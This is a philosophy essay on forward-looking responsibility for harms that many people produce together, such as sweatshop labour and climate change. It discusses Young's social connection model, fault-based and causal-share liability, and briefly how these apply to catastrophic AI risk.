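# Forward-looking responsibility for harms that many people produce

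## Blaming for a harm and making it right

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something in the future, whether or not the person who has the duty is to blame for the current situation. Philosophers contrast it with backward-looking responsibility, which is answerability for something already done, and which people have in mind when they blame someone, punish her or make her pay compensation. In simple cases the same person has both. A driver who dents a parked car is at fault and should pay for the repair. The two no longer coincide when thousands of people and firms produce a harm together, because nobody can say who caused which part of it, and the harm still needs putting right.

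The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) worked through the problem in *Responsibility and Global Justice* with the example of sweatshop clothing. She describes factories whose workers are mostly female and often as young as 13 or 14. In peak season they work 10 to 16 hours a day, and sometimes through the night if an order is late. Workers too ill to come in often lose their jobs. Exits are blocked, drinking water is dirty, and people who try to organise a union risk being fired, beaten and in some cases killed. Wages are often far below the legal minimum, and employers frequently fail to pay even those.

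Many firms stand between these workers and the shopper. Young describes a supply chain that the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman traced around 2001. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought finished clothes from an American importer. The importer passed the retailer's specifications to an exporter in the Philippines, the exporter hired a local contractor, and the contractor shared the work among many small factories, which sent some of it to women sewing at home. J.C. Penney had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and Disney licensed products in over 30,000 factories. The workers' wages often came to less than 6% of the price in the shop.

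Hardly anyone in the chain sets out to make the workers suffer. The factory owner says he will lose the order if he charges more, and he may be right, since small subcontractors are often close to insolvency. The exporter is under the same pressure from the brand, and the shopper has never heard of the factory. Governments of poor countries say they need the jobs and must compete for them with low taxes and light regulation.

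Maeve McKeown disputes that the people at the top are so innocent. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024), a collection of fourteen chapters on Young's idea, she argues that the large garment companies work to keep labour cheap by lobbying, writing the industry's standards themselves and adopting lax codes of conduct. She gives the detailed evidence in a separate book, so the chapter alone does not fully support her claims. Even if she is right, her charge applies only to the companies, and Young's account of the subcontractor and the shopper still largely holds.

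### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who is responsible for the workers' condition can mean at least five different things. Causal responsibility means being among the causes, and it implies no judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breaking down. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for what one did, and it normally requires a voluntary act and adequate knowledge of the situation. A captain who neglects his ship and loses it is morally responsible for the wreck. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. The same captain was responsible for the ship's safety from the day he took command, before anything had gone wrong.

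The remaining two senses come from the political philosopher David Miller, whose account Butt (2016) summarises in *Historical Emissions*. Outcome responsibility means being credited or charged with the results of one's conduct. Miller distinguishes it from moral responsibility because people can be responsible for results that deserve neither praise nor blame. A clumsy gardener, for example, is responsible for his disappointing garden but has done nothing morally wrong. Remedial responsibility is a special duty to put a bad situation right, which not everyone shares equally. Someone who promises to pay for any damage a friend does acquires this duty without having caused the damage. Miller thinks several kinds of connection can determine who must remedy a harm.

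Causal, moral and outcome responsibility concern what has already happened, while role and remedial responsibility concern what someone must now do. A duty to act now may still rest on a past fact, and much of the debate is confused about this. Butt discusses two principles for deciding who must pay for climate change. Both impose a duty to pay from now on, but the "polluter pays" principle bases that duty on past emissions, while the "ability to pay" principle bases it on present wealth.

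In ordinary life, too, a person can have a duty to pay for a harm without being to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. He could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the shop. Few people would blame him, but most would expect him to offer something towards the cost. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein frames the issue as whether losses should lie where they fall. If John owes nothing, Jane bears the loss. Similarly, concluding that nobody is at fault for the harm to sweatshop workers, and stopping there, means deciding that the workers will bear all of it.

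### Structural injustice and structural harm

For Young, structural injustice exists when the combined actions of people within institutions put large categories of people under a "systematic threat of domination or deprivation". Domination here means, roughly, that others hold standing power over them and can use it to harm them. Deprivation means that they lack the means to develop and exercise their capacities. In her definition, the same processes also "enable others to dominate or give them access to an abundance of resources." Young regards this as a moral wrong distinct from an individual's misdeed and from a state's deliberate repression. She holds that those who take part in an unjust structure must work to change it.

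Blame is hard to assign in such cases partly because there are many contributors, though this matters less than one might think. Jude Browne, in Browne and McKeown's collection, discusses an example from the philosophers Barry and Macdonald in which ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car. Any five could have done it, so no single pusher was necessary, but all ten are liable. The number of contributors becomes an obstacle when it combines with three other features of the clothing trade.

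The rock-pushers did something that everyone recognises as wrong, whereas the retailer who spends more on advertising than on wages and the shopper who buys the shirt are doing what is accepted and normal for people in their position. People are usually blamed for departing from accepted practice, but here the accepted practice is itself the problem.

Nobody can trace one purchase through the importer, the exporter, the contractor and the factory to one worker's unpaid hour, because too many other decisions come in between. The harm is also still going on, whereas a robbery or an oil spill is over by the time anyone asks who should answer for it, so the answer can aim at restoring what was there before. Young claims that for each sweatshop that closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. She gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound enough, since the incentive to open another factory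 lasts as long as the orders and the poverty do.

Blame is still useful. At Rana Plaza in Bangladesh in 2013, more than 2,000 garment workers entered an eight-storey building in which deep cracks had appeared the day before. They had begged not to go in, but their managers insisted. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people. We can blame those managers without a new theory of responsibility, and Young says that owners who break labour law, and the thugs who beat workers for them, deserve punishment. But she argues that punishing them does not absolve anyone else, including the brands that place the orders and their customers.

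Not every bad result of combined conduct is an injustice. Jonathan Wolff, in Browne and McKeown's collection, distinguishes the existence of a social structure, the harm it does, and the judgement that the harm is unjust. When millions of people start to shop online, existing shops lose money, but if their owners still make a decent profit, it is doubtful that anyone has wronged them. If every household in a valley burns fallen wood and the smoke makes everyone ill, nobody profits at anybody else's expense, but there is still strong reason to do something about the smoke. The wider term "structural harm" covers such cases as well as unjust ones. It means any harm or risk that arises from many agents' combined conduct and that nobody can trace to individual acts.

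Browne and McKeown differ on how much it matters whether a harm can be traced to particular agents. Browne thinks untraceability could be seen as the defining feature of structural injustice, which would exclude human trafficking, for example, because the traffickers can be found. McKeown sorts structural injustices into three kinds. They are "pure" when nobody intends or could foresee them and nobody has the capacity to remedy them, "avoidable" when powerful agents could foresee and remedy them but fail to, and "deliberate" when powerful agents keep them going for gain. Sweatshops are her example of the deliberate kind. The two views are closer than they look, because one can know which companies keep a structure in place without knowing which of their acts injured which worker.

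### A harm that has not happened

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that AI systems will help bring about death or destruction on a vast scale because people misuse them, they malfunction or their makers lose control of them. Many people would have contributed to such a catastrophe, including the companies that train the systems, the firms that supply chips and data centres, investors, researchers who publish methods, customers whose spending funds the next system, and governments that permit or subsidise the work. Since it has not happened, there is no harm to repair or compensate. Some contributors may already deserve blame for running the risk, but the main duty is to prevent the catastrophe. Paying afterwards would be a poor substitute, because no company could make amends to the dead and the bill might exceed everything it owns.

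Much of Young's description applies here. As Wolff notes, her definition includes threatened harms as well as those that have occurred. Most contributors act lawfully, and competition limits what they can do. A developer who slows down for safety may fall behind one who does not, just as a subcontractor who raises wages may lose an order. The process is also ongoing, and the other firms would continue it if one stopped.

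The fit is worse on who suffers and who gains. Young has in mind groups whose social position exposes them to deprivation while others benefit from theirs, but a catastrophe might kill investors along with bystanders. One can answer that the risk itself is unjust, because a few people make the decisions and take most of the profit while everyone bears the danger, including people who had no say. That is a serious reply, but it shows only that the risk is shared unjustly. The danger could still be a problem if it were shared fairly. Wolff's reading leaves more room for such a case, because he prefers to treat Young's wording as a sufficient condition rather than a strict definition, and he doubts that one group's deprivation always requires another group's gain.

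Another difficulty is that only a few companies work at the frontier of AI. If these firms build the most capable systems, and can foresee the danger and act on it, then the risk is at most "avoidable" in McKeown's terms, and ordinary blame may be enough for some acts. Estlund (2020) asks whether it matters much that a social condition is unjust if everyone agrees that it is bad. It matters for the choice of theory, because Young derives her duty from obligations of justice. Anyone extending that duty to AI must either show an injustice or supply another ground, whereas the term "structural harm" requires neither.

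### Five tests

A way of assigning duties may be appealing in principle and still fail to repair an old harm or prevent a new one. Whether it succeeds depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does it name someone for every task? Ending sweatshop conditions involves many separate jobs, among them inspecting the exits, raising wages, enforcing the law and paying for the enforcement. A duty that falls on "everyone" fails here unless there is some further step that turns it into particular jobs for particular people.

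2. Can those named do it? A subcontractor near insolvency cannot double wages by himself, and a government with a small tax base cannot staff an inspectorate. Sometimes people can do together what none of them can do alone. Young thinks this is true of shoppers.

3. Is it fair to them? Butt quotes the philosopher Simon Caney, who finds it "extremely harsh" to charge past emitters of greenhouse gases for damage that they could not have anticipated. Fairness to the victims counts as well, since they bear whatever the others escape.

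4. Does it discourage adding to the harm? If the bill always goes to the richest party, a poorer one that keeps polluting has no reason to stop. Penalties for fault do better on this score, at least where a court can find the fault.

5. Can the evidence it needs be had? To charge people by fault one must establish what they knew and when, and Butt reports that another philosopher, Axel Gosseries, considers dates from 1840 to 1995 for the point at which ignorance about emissions stopped being an excuse. To charge them by causal share, meaning the fraction of a harm or risk put down to one contributor, one needs a measure of each contribution. To charge them by wealth one needs only their accounts. For a catastrophe that has not happened the demand is stiffer, because the evidence has to be available beforehand, while the size of the risk, and each contributor's part in it, are still matters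 of estimate.

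## The case for sharing duties by fault and causal contribution

The most familiar way to share out a duty is to assign it to the people who made it necessary. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, says it is widely held in law, public debate and philosophy that how fair it is to make someone pay compensation depends on how responsible she is for the harm. Suppose a burglar smashes all the crockery in a house. Either somebody pays for a new set or the owner goes without, and almost everyone would make the burglar pay. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, explains that the burglar decided whether there would be any damage, so anyone else made to pay could complain that he had no way of avoiding it. People have a strong interest in controlling what they will owe, because they can't use the money and time that go on a debt for anything else they wanted to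 do.

Charging contributors also gives them a reason to stop. A factory that pours waste into a river usually does so because treating the waste would cost money. If the public pays for the cleaning, the factory keeps the saving and has no financial reason to limit its waste. As Jubb points out, the public then faces a bill that it cannot control and can expect to rise. If the factory instead pays a charge that rises with the amount it pours, each extra barrel adds to its own costs.

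### Who is liable

Young considers the liability model indispensable to a legal system that respects people as individuals, though not sufficient for structural injustice. Holding an agent responsible under this model requires showing that the agent's action helped to cause the harm, that the action was voluntary, and that the agent knew enough about the situation. People who had no real choice, or whose ignorance was excusable, escape some or all of the blame. The agent may be a company, if it makes sense to treat the company as a single agent. Vallentyne (2010) sets out much the same conditions in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*. He imagines someone who throws a stone at a tree and breaks the window of a house behind it. She did not know the house was there and had no reason to know. She caused the damage, but in his view she is not responsible for it in the sense that matters for compensation.

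The law of torts, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, makes the idea of fault more precise. According to Barry and Peterson, in *Dealing Fairly with the Costs to the Poor*, an agent must normally bear the cost of a harm if she causally contributed to it, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken given what was foreseeable, and caused the harm through that carelessness. So a driver who was on the phone would not be liable for hitting someone whom the most attentive driver would also have hit. In their example, a driver who is obeying every signal is also not liable if he swerves to avoid a child who runs into the road and hits a parked car.

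Strict liability drops the requirement of fault. In Jubb's example, an owner does nothing wrong by leaving a pet dog in the back garden for an hour, but must pay if the dog digs under the fence and tears up the neighbour's washing. The rule is easy to defend on Jubb's own ground, since the owner chose to keep a dog and the neighbour had no say in it. But somebody must still show whose dog it was, so strict liability extends the liability model to blameless contributors but not to harms that nobody can trace.

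### Dividing the bill

Several people are often at fault for the same harm. Barry and Peterson describe a driver talking on his phone who hits a pedestrian crossing against a red light without looking. Most modern legal systems would divide the cost of the injuries between them according to their fault. People other than the one who did the damage can also be at fault. If a teenager gets drunk and drives a borrowed car into a tree, the shop assistant who sold her the alcohol without asking her age is partly liable. If the car's owners bought the alcohol themselves, they may lose any claim against the teenager.

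Tadros raises the difficulty that whether a person ends up at fault depends partly on decisions others made about her. He cites the historian Elizabeth Hinton's finding that in the United States in the 1970s the authorities tended to rehabilitate young white offenders and punish young black ones, and he thinks the punishment may well have led to more crime later. He concludes that a society can distribute responsibility itself unfairly, not that those who offended again weren't responsible. Similarly, in the clothing trade, a subcontractor close to insolvency has far more opportunities to be at fault than the brand that sets his price.

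One can also divide a bill by causal contribution. On the proportional rule, a contributor's share is its own contribution divided by the sum of all contributions:

share of contributor *i* = c*ᵢ* ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + c*ₙ*)

If one factory released 20% of the effluent in a river and another released 80%, the first pays 20% of the cost and the second pays the rest. Jubb argues that any other split would wrong the smaller polluter in the same way as charging a bystander, because both would be paying for something that another party controlled.

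Sharing by fault and sharing by contribution can give opposite results. Suppose the smaller factory knew that its effluent was poisonous and hid the fact, while the larger one had good reason to think its own was harmless. The smaller factory owes nearly everything if shares follow fault, but a fifth if they follow contribution. An obvious compromise uses fault to decide who pays and contribution to decide how much. Jubb's proposal is similar but replaces fault with control. He thinks contributors should pay if they could have avoided contributing without much sacrifice, and if paying would not cripple them or deter others from useful activity. He would not charge shoppers who switch to a new supermarket and so ruin the local grocers, because nobody could shop sensibly while tracking the effects of each purchase on every shop. He thinks society as a whole should provide a safety net for the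 grocers.

Jubb's emphasis on control also makes the rule easier to apply. If the factories together release four times as much effluent as it takes to kill all the fish in a lake, nobody can say which factory killed which fish. Jubb thinks it is enough that everyone knows effluent kills fish and that each factory controlled how much it released. Similarly, if one of two equally dangerous carcinogens happens by luck to cause most of the cancers, he thinks the firms that released them should pay according to how much each released, since neither could control the luck.

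According to *Causation and Divisible Injury*, a note by the barristers' chambers 3PB, English courts treat a harm as divisible when they can attribute separate parts of it to separate causes, as with a form of brain damage that gets worse with the dose. Each contributor is then liable for the part they caused. When the harm is indivisible, the defendant is liable for the whole. This protects the victim, but it is hard on whichever contributor the victim manages to find.

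### Dividing a risk

The proportional rule can be adapted to harms that have not happened. Vallentyne argues that people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their choices raised its chance, provided they knew this. Someone who punctures a sound tyre is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures a tyre that was about to fail anyway. Vallentyne measures the increase by comparing the chance of the outcome just before the agent chose with its chance given her choice. On the risk version of the rule, a contributor's share is how much it raised the chance of disaster, divided by the sum of everyone's increases.

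Charging people for the risks they create has an advantage over waiting for the harm. Vallentyne imagines two people who throw identical stones at a window, one of whom misses because of a gust of wind. He thinks they are equally responsible in the strictest sense, because the wind was not part of either person's agency. Charging by outcome would bill only the person who hit the window, whereas charging by risk would treat them alike and raise the money early enough to spend it on prevention.

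The shares may not add up to the joint risk, however. Suppose two firms each independently create a 10% chance of the same disaster. The chance that neither causes it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the joint risk is 19%. Closing either firm would lower the risk to 10%, a drop of 9 percentage points. The two drops total 18 points. The remaining point, which belongs to neither firm alone, is the chance that both would have caused the disaster, and closing one firm does not remove it. With ten such firms, the joint risk is about 65%, closing one lowers it by less than 4 points, and about 26 points belong to no single firm.

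The rule can still divide the bill because it uses the ratio of the contributions, so ten identical firms would pay a tenth each. The choice of measure matters more when the firms differ. If one firm creates a 20% chance of disaster and another creates a 5% chance, the first owes 80% of the bill if contribution is measured by the risk each would pose alone, and about 83% if it is measured by how much the risk would fall without each. That gap is small enough to settle by convention. The gap is much larger when the danger arises only from a combination, as when one company publishes a method and another supplies the computing power to use it. Neither would pose any risk alone, so the first measure makes neither responsible, but removing either would remove the whole risk, so the second makes each responsible for all of it.

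Vallentyne describes his account as highly exploratory. He assumes that objective chances exist and that the agent knows them, but nobody knows the objective chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Polluters who are dead

The best-known application of sharing by contribution is the "polluter pays" principle, under which anyone who pollutes a river must clean it up or compensate the people harmed. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, thinks the principle is sound in itself, because it deters would-be polluters and recognises that people who expect to benefit from what they do should also answer for the damage they cause. But he denies that we can use it to decide who should pay for past greenhouse gas emissions.

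Most of the people who produced those emissions more than a generation ago are dead, so the costs would fall on their descendants. Miller himself offers a reply. If my grandfather stole a painting from yours and I keep it on my wall, knowing how he got it, I am not to blame for the theft, but I am responsible for failing to give it back. The same goes for a village that still uses a machine its previous inhabitants stole from the next village. This reply works only if something, such as a family or a village, has lasted from the wrong to the present, but the emitters were individuals and companies, many of which no longer exist.

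States last longer, but Miller doubts that the present German state should answer for East Germany's heavy industry, or that people should answer for policies that neither they nor their predecessors had any control over. He prefers to assign responsibility to nations, arguing that people who take pride in their forebears' achievements, and who live well because their country industrialised, cannot disown the harm it caused. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the descendants then owe something largely because they have gained, which is closer to the benefit principle than to "polluter pays".

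Miller thinks no one can be blamed for emissions before about 1985, when he says their danger became common knowledge. But he holds that a duty to repair harm does not require blame. A factory that had no reason to think its waste harmful must still repair the damage once the harm is discovered. He allows exceptions where the causal link is very indirect or where the process brought large benefits to the wider community, and the early industrial countries could argue that both apply to them.

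Miller puts most weight on a different objection, that the early emissions may have done little harm by themselves. He estimates that if all emissions had stopped in 1985, long-term warming would have been no more than 1°C, and he expects damage to grow faster than emissions and to jump at certain thresholds. Most of the harm that people fear comes from adding later emissions to earlier ones. The early emitters could still be responsible for that harm if they had foreseen it. If ten travellers hire one camel and it collapses when the ninth loads her bags, the first is as responsible as the ninth, since everybody could see what was coming. But the early emitters could not, and their successors could have cut back once they knew.

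Joseph Chan, who commented on Miller's lecture, replied with the example of a tree trunk that serves as a bridge over a ravine. One group has long used it for trade, while another has crossed only rarely, to get medical help. When the second group also starts to trade, the trunk turns out to be worn out. Chan thinks the first group should pay most of the cost of a new bridge. Miller answers that this conclusion assumes each crossing weakened the trunk. If the trunk would have lasted forever under the old pattern of use, the groups might naturally share the cost according to what each expects to gain from the new bridge.

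Chan's argument seems stronger to me. By Miller's own account, the damage depends on cumulative emissions, so early emissions used up room that later ones needed, much as early crossings weaken a trunk before it cracks. The remaining question is whether the early emitters took more than their fair share of that room. Miller doubts that they did, partly because later generations gained technology in return, and partly because he thinks developing countries are entitled to emit enough for their development, but not necessarily as much as the rich countries once did.

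Governments have known since the mid-1980s that they needed an agreement, and he concedes that countries that kept emitting above the limits set at Kyoto in 1997 should bear a larger share of the burden, if those limits were reasonable. A defender of "polluter pays" can accept this and keep a narrower principle that covers only those who knew. That principle suits AI fairly well, because the companies that build the most capable systems still exist and have been warned of the risks.

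### Acting on a suspicion

Sharing duties this way assumes that we can tell who contributed. Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, starts from the widely held view that agents are responsible for addressing acute deprivation insofar as they have contributed, or are contributing, to it. He then asks what people who hold this principle should do when they do not know whether they contributed, or how much.

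Courts deal with such doubts by fixing who has the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be and what evidence counts. Barry and Peterson argue that no way of setting these standards is neutral, and that the right one depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Suppose a factory may have released a chemical that made the children at a nearby school ill. A court should demand very strong proof to convict the owner of a crime, but it can make her pay damages if it finds it more likely than not that the chemical contributed. Slight evidence may be enough to stop further releases, at least until someone has studied them. And if the owner suspects that she helped to make the children ill, she has some reason to contribute to their treatment, even if nobody could prove it.

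The argument for the lower standard compares the harm of holding responsible an agent who did not contribute with the harm of letting off an agent who did and leaving the victims with nothing. Barry and Peterson apply this to a rich country that may have harmed a poor one during the financial crisis that began in 2008. If the United States had wrongly assumed that it was at fault and given away 0.7% of its stimulus package, it would have lost about $4.9 billion, roughly the cost of 11 days of the Iraq war. The people wrongly left without help would probably have stayed destitute, since no global system of social insurance existed to support them.

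They give no formula, but their reasoning fits a simple one. If *p* is the probability that the agent contributed, *C* is how bad it is to charge the agent wrongly, and *H* is how bad it is to wrongly leave the victims without help, the agent should pay when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If leaving the victims destitute is nine times as bad as charging the wrong party, any probability above 10% is enough.

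Barry concludes that even agents who only suspect they may have contributed substantially to acute deprivation should try to address it. I find this convincing for a rich firm that has reason to suspect it contributed. His conclusion helps less when no one can trace the causes at all.

The duty depends largely on the agent's wealth. *C* is small because the country is rich, and a poor country under the same suspicion might owe nothing. That may be the right result, but it comes from the capacity principle. The duty is also hard to enforce, as Barry and Peterson accept when they call it ethical and not legal. It will therefore weigh most on the conscientious, and a firm can avoid forming suspicions by not investigating. Finally, the word "substantially" exempts most people in a large structure, since a shopper has no reason to suspect that buying a shirt contributed substantially to any harm.

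Even a well-founded suspicion does not establish how much anyone should pay. Jubb can divide the bill for a polluted river because effluent can be measured in litres. He doubts that contribution can be measured when the agents depend on one another, and so he thinks Young relies on it too widely. In the clothing trade, no common unit measures both a retailer's deadline and a government's tax exemption. Similarly, in AI, one could compare two developers by the computing power they use, but could not compare a developer that way with an investor or with a researcher who published a useful method.

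Barry's argument is more useful before harm occurs than after. If slight evidence is enough to halt the release of a chemical near a school, it may also be enough to make a developer stop and test a system, even before anyone has worked out the developer's share.

### Shares that nobody pays

Some contributors cannot be found. If known factories account for 60% of the effluent in a river and nobody can identify the source of the rest, the proportional rule leaves the people downstream to bear 40% of the cost. Making the known factories pay it all, as the English courts do with indivisible harm, would charge them for what others did, which the rule was meant to prevent.

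Other contributors are known but have no money. Jubb describes a person who wrongfully destroys a very expensive art collection and could pay for it only by giving up the means of subsistence or the freedom to choose an occupation. He thinks it may be wrong to make her pay in full. Her fault and contribution do not determine who should then cover the shortfall.

Blameless contributors also pose a problem, because they helped cause the harm but were not at fault. If only those at fault must remedy the harm, the victims of an innocent mistake bear the loss themselves, though they are innocent too, while requiring every contributor to help remedy it places a burden on innocent people.

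The last difficulty is that some harms are too large for victims to collect full compensation. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 10% risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm can never pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is $1 billion. Liability after the event would give it a hundredth of the incentive it ought to have. If the disaster also killed the claimants and destroyed the courts, the firm could expect to pay nothing. Only a charge or a prohibition imposed beforehand could then give it a reason to be careful, and somebody would have to estimate the risk to set it.

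## Young's view: those who take part in an unjust structure must work to change it

A duty can't be divided according to how much each person contributed when nobody can measure the contributions, and Young thinks this is normal in large markets and institutions. She therefore doesn't try to work out each person's contribution. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a forward-looking duty to change it.

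Young (2003) presented an early version of the model in a lecture about housing, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, and applied it to sweatshops in essays of 2004 and 2005. She died in 2006, and her unfinished book on the subject appeared in 2011 as *Responsibility for Justice*. Her husband writes in the preface that, apart from minor editing, the text is as she left it in 2005. But Risse (2011), in a review also titled *Responsibility for Justice*, points out that the book mentions the financial collapse of 2008, so an editor must have added at least that passage.

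### Where duties of justice come from

Young argues that people owe one another justice because they deal with one another, even if they live under different governments, as a shopper in Chicago and a seamstress in Manila do. People who trade, work together or get in one another's way can rightly expect fair terms from each other. They need political institutions because these dealings lead to conflict and unequal power. The duties of justice therefore come before states, which are among the tools for carrying them out. Many philosophers, including John Rawls and David Miller, have held instead that these duties apply only among people who live under one constitution or belong to one nation. Young adds that national borders result more from power than from moral right.

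She also rejects the opposite view, which she attributes to Peter Singer and Peter Unger, that we have identical duties to all human beings and must reduce suffering everywhere until we begin to suffer ourselves. She thinks this demands too much and ignores the special duties that come with particular relationships. In her view, some social relation has to connect the two parties: "It is not enough to say that the others are human."

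Young (2004), in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, borrows an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill to show that the shopper and the seamstress have such a relation. O'Neill holds that a person has obligations to everyone whose conduct she takes for granted when she acts. Someone looking for a cheap sweatshirt relies on people to sew it and ship it, and on managers to keep costs down, for example by not fitting smoke detectors and sprinklers. Even if she never thinks of these people, she cannot consistently depend on them and then deny any connection to them when they complain of injustice. O'Neill adds that those who can do more about the conditions that make others vulnerable have greater obligations.

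Young's argument shows that participants are connected to the people harmed more convincingly than it explains what that connection requires. A shopper might agree that she owes the seamstress fair terms but say that she met them by paying the price on the label. Young has to answer that the terms of the whole arrangement are unfair and that no single payment can fix them.

### How ordinary conduct keeps a structure going

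Young's lecture uses the story of Sandy, a single mother with two children, to explain what taking part in a structure means. Sandy is a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. When a developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums, she looks for a flat nearer her job. The few flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She uses her savings as a down payment on a car so that she can live further out, and settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent before moving in. She no longer has the money, and the family may become homeless.

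Sandy has done nothing to bring this on herself. Nor is it bad luck, like being hit by lightning, because a housing market of this kind predictably leaves many people in her position. It is also hard to find anyone who wronged her. The landlord sold a building he was entitled to sell. Affluent professionals wanted to move back to the city centre, and investors paid for the kind of flats they wanted.

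Young draws on two sociologists and a philosopher to explain how such conduct forms a structure. Peter Blau described a society as a set of connected positions, and the positions of a tenant, a property owner and the head of a zoning board give them different options. Anthony Giddens argued that people act on the rules and resources they find, and by doing so keep them in existence. Sandy prefers the suburbs partly because people generally regard them as more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, shops and better schools follow them, the city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, and the belief becomes true. Young takes from Jean-Paul Sartre the point that past decisions leave physical traces. The route that planners chose for a railway line decades ago still affects who can get to work.

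No one can say that a particular buyer of a renovated flat caused Sandy's landlord to sell. But the structure consists of many people acting in this way, and Young thinks that is enough to give each of them a duty to help change it, even if none of them is to blame.

Young does not make clear how far participation extends. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr asks whether a public employee takes part in the clothing trade if taxes on the trade pay some of her salary. He also asks whether a shareholder loses the duty by selling her shares, and whether someone could escape every such duty by moving to the forest and cutting ties with civilisation. The shareholder question matters most in practice, because if selling ends the duty, the easiest way to comply is to sell, and the buyer then takes the seller's place.

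### Guilt and political responsibility

Young calls the duty "political responsibility" and takes much of the idea from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Writing about Germany after Nazism, Arendt held that guilt is personal and belongs only to those who took part in the crimes. She was impatient with young Germans who professed guilt for things they had not done, which she thought was easy sentimentality. But she also held that members of a political community may have to answer for what it does in their name, even if they are innocent themselves.

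Young takes from Arendt this distinction between guilt and responsibility, and also a broad sense of "political" that covers any work people do together to build public institutions, whether or not they do it through the state.

Young disagrees with Arendt about what makes people responsible. Arendt thinks it is belonging to a political community, while Young thinks it is taking part in the processes that produce the injustice. On Young's view, the Chicago shopper can therefore be responsible for what happens in Manila, and no one is responsible for an injustice merely because she holds a particular passport. *Debating Collective Responsibility* (2017) defends Arendt on this point, presenting Arendt's collective responsibility as already political, and therefore forward-looking, and as compatible with Young's. That may be right about what the responsibility involves, but the two views still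 hold different people responsible, and Young's is more useful for the clothing trade, which crosses dozens of borders.

### Five differences from liability

Young lists five features that distinguish her model from the liability model. First, it does not isolate culprits. When a court convicts one suspect, it usually clears the others by implication, and a legal system ought to do this because people need to know whether they are accused. On Young's model, punishing a factory owner does not clear anyone else of responsibility.

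Under her model, people also judge the background conditions that a court normally takes as given. A court compares what happened with a normal state of affairs and tries to put the victim back where she would have been. It can order an employer to pay legal wages he withheld, but if the legal wage is too low to live on, the worker will still be poor. Young notes that unemployment is usually high in regions with sweatshops, so every bad job has several applicants and those who get one tend not to complain, and a court has nothing to correct in these conditions. Similarly, neither law nor custom requires anything of a landlord who sells his building, and a rule that made him rehouse Sandy would itself change the structure.

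Young's model focuses mainly on the future. Its difference from punishment, which focuses more on the past, is one of emphasis, since punishment can also deter future crimes, and people who want to change a structure have to study its history to understand how it works. But Young writes that political responsibility "seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results."

This leads to her strongest claim against the previous approach. Because nobody can trace particular outcomes to particular people, she says there is "no point" in seeking redress from all the contributors, and only them, in proportion to what each contributed. Her premise does not support so strong a claim. A government could charge clothing brands a fixed sum for every garment they order and spend the money on factory inspections, without knowing which garment harmed which worker. Jubb's polluters likewise paid by the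 litre, though no one could say whose effluent killed which fish. Young's claim holds better for the lenders, advertisers and governments that help to keep the trade as it is, because their contributions cannot be measured in a common unit.

Giving up redress also disadvantages victims. As Gunnemyr reads the model, participants must make the structure less likely to produce injustice in future, but need not compensate the people it has already harmed. Under this reading, the model would not require them to compensate a seamstress who lost the use of her hand in a fire last year.

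She would have to rely on the liability model. This is one reason it matters that Young wants to supplement that model, not replace it. Young thinks competition cannot excuse sixteen-hour days, beatings or a refusal to let people use the bathroom. She objects that people tend to stop once they have found the factory's owner liable.

Responsibility in Young's model is shared, in a sense she takes from the philosopher Larry May. May distinguishes shared responsibility from collective responsibility, which a company can have for something even when none of its employees is responsible for it. Shared responsibility belongs to each person individually, but only in part, because no one produced the outcome alone and no one can identify her own part in it. A participant therefore cannot fulfill her responsibility by doing a fixed portion of the work while the sweatshops carry on as before.

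Finally, people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. One shopper who gives up sweatshop clothing will not improve conditions in any factory. Young wants the shopper to persuade others that the conditions are unacceptable and to work with them to change the rules. New laws are often the most effective means, but Young thinks governments seldom make them work without active public support. Risse reports that she ends her chapter on global justice by calling for "vocal criticism, organized contestation, a measure of indignation, and concerted public pressure". In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown develops this into a duty to take part in global civil society, meaning the associations and campaigns through which people act across borders.

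Young's claim that people can discharge this responsibility only through collective action fits shoppers better than it fits the largest participants. A retailer like J.C. Penney can do a good deal by itself, for instance by giving factories longer to fill its orders. It may lose some business to competitors by doing so, which gives it a reason to want them to join in, but it doesn't have to wait for them.

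### What each participant should do

Young does not list the actions that each person in the clothing trade must take to meet their shared responsibility. She distinguishes a duty in the narrow sense, which is a rule that one fulfils by doing as it says, from a responsibility, which is an obligation to bring about a result by whatever means seem best. A person can follow every rule and still fail in a responsibility. Gunnemyr gives the example of a parent who must make sure that his children learn to swim, but can largely decide how and when.

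Young gives participants parameters to reason with instead of rules. In her lecture she named connection, power, privilege and interest. In the book she replaces connection with collective ability. Dropping connection makes sense, since everyone who has the duty is already connected to the injustice.

Power is the influence that an agent's position gives it over the process. Agents who cannot respond to every injustice should concentrate on those they can influence most. Privilege means having gained from the structure. Young holds that privileged people have a special responsibility because they can change their habits without serious hardship, not because they are to blame. Interest is an agent's stake in keeping or changing the structure. Collective ability, as Risse describes it, is the capacity to mobilise people. Young also says in the lecture that long-lasting and widespread violations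 of basic rights should come before lesser injustices.

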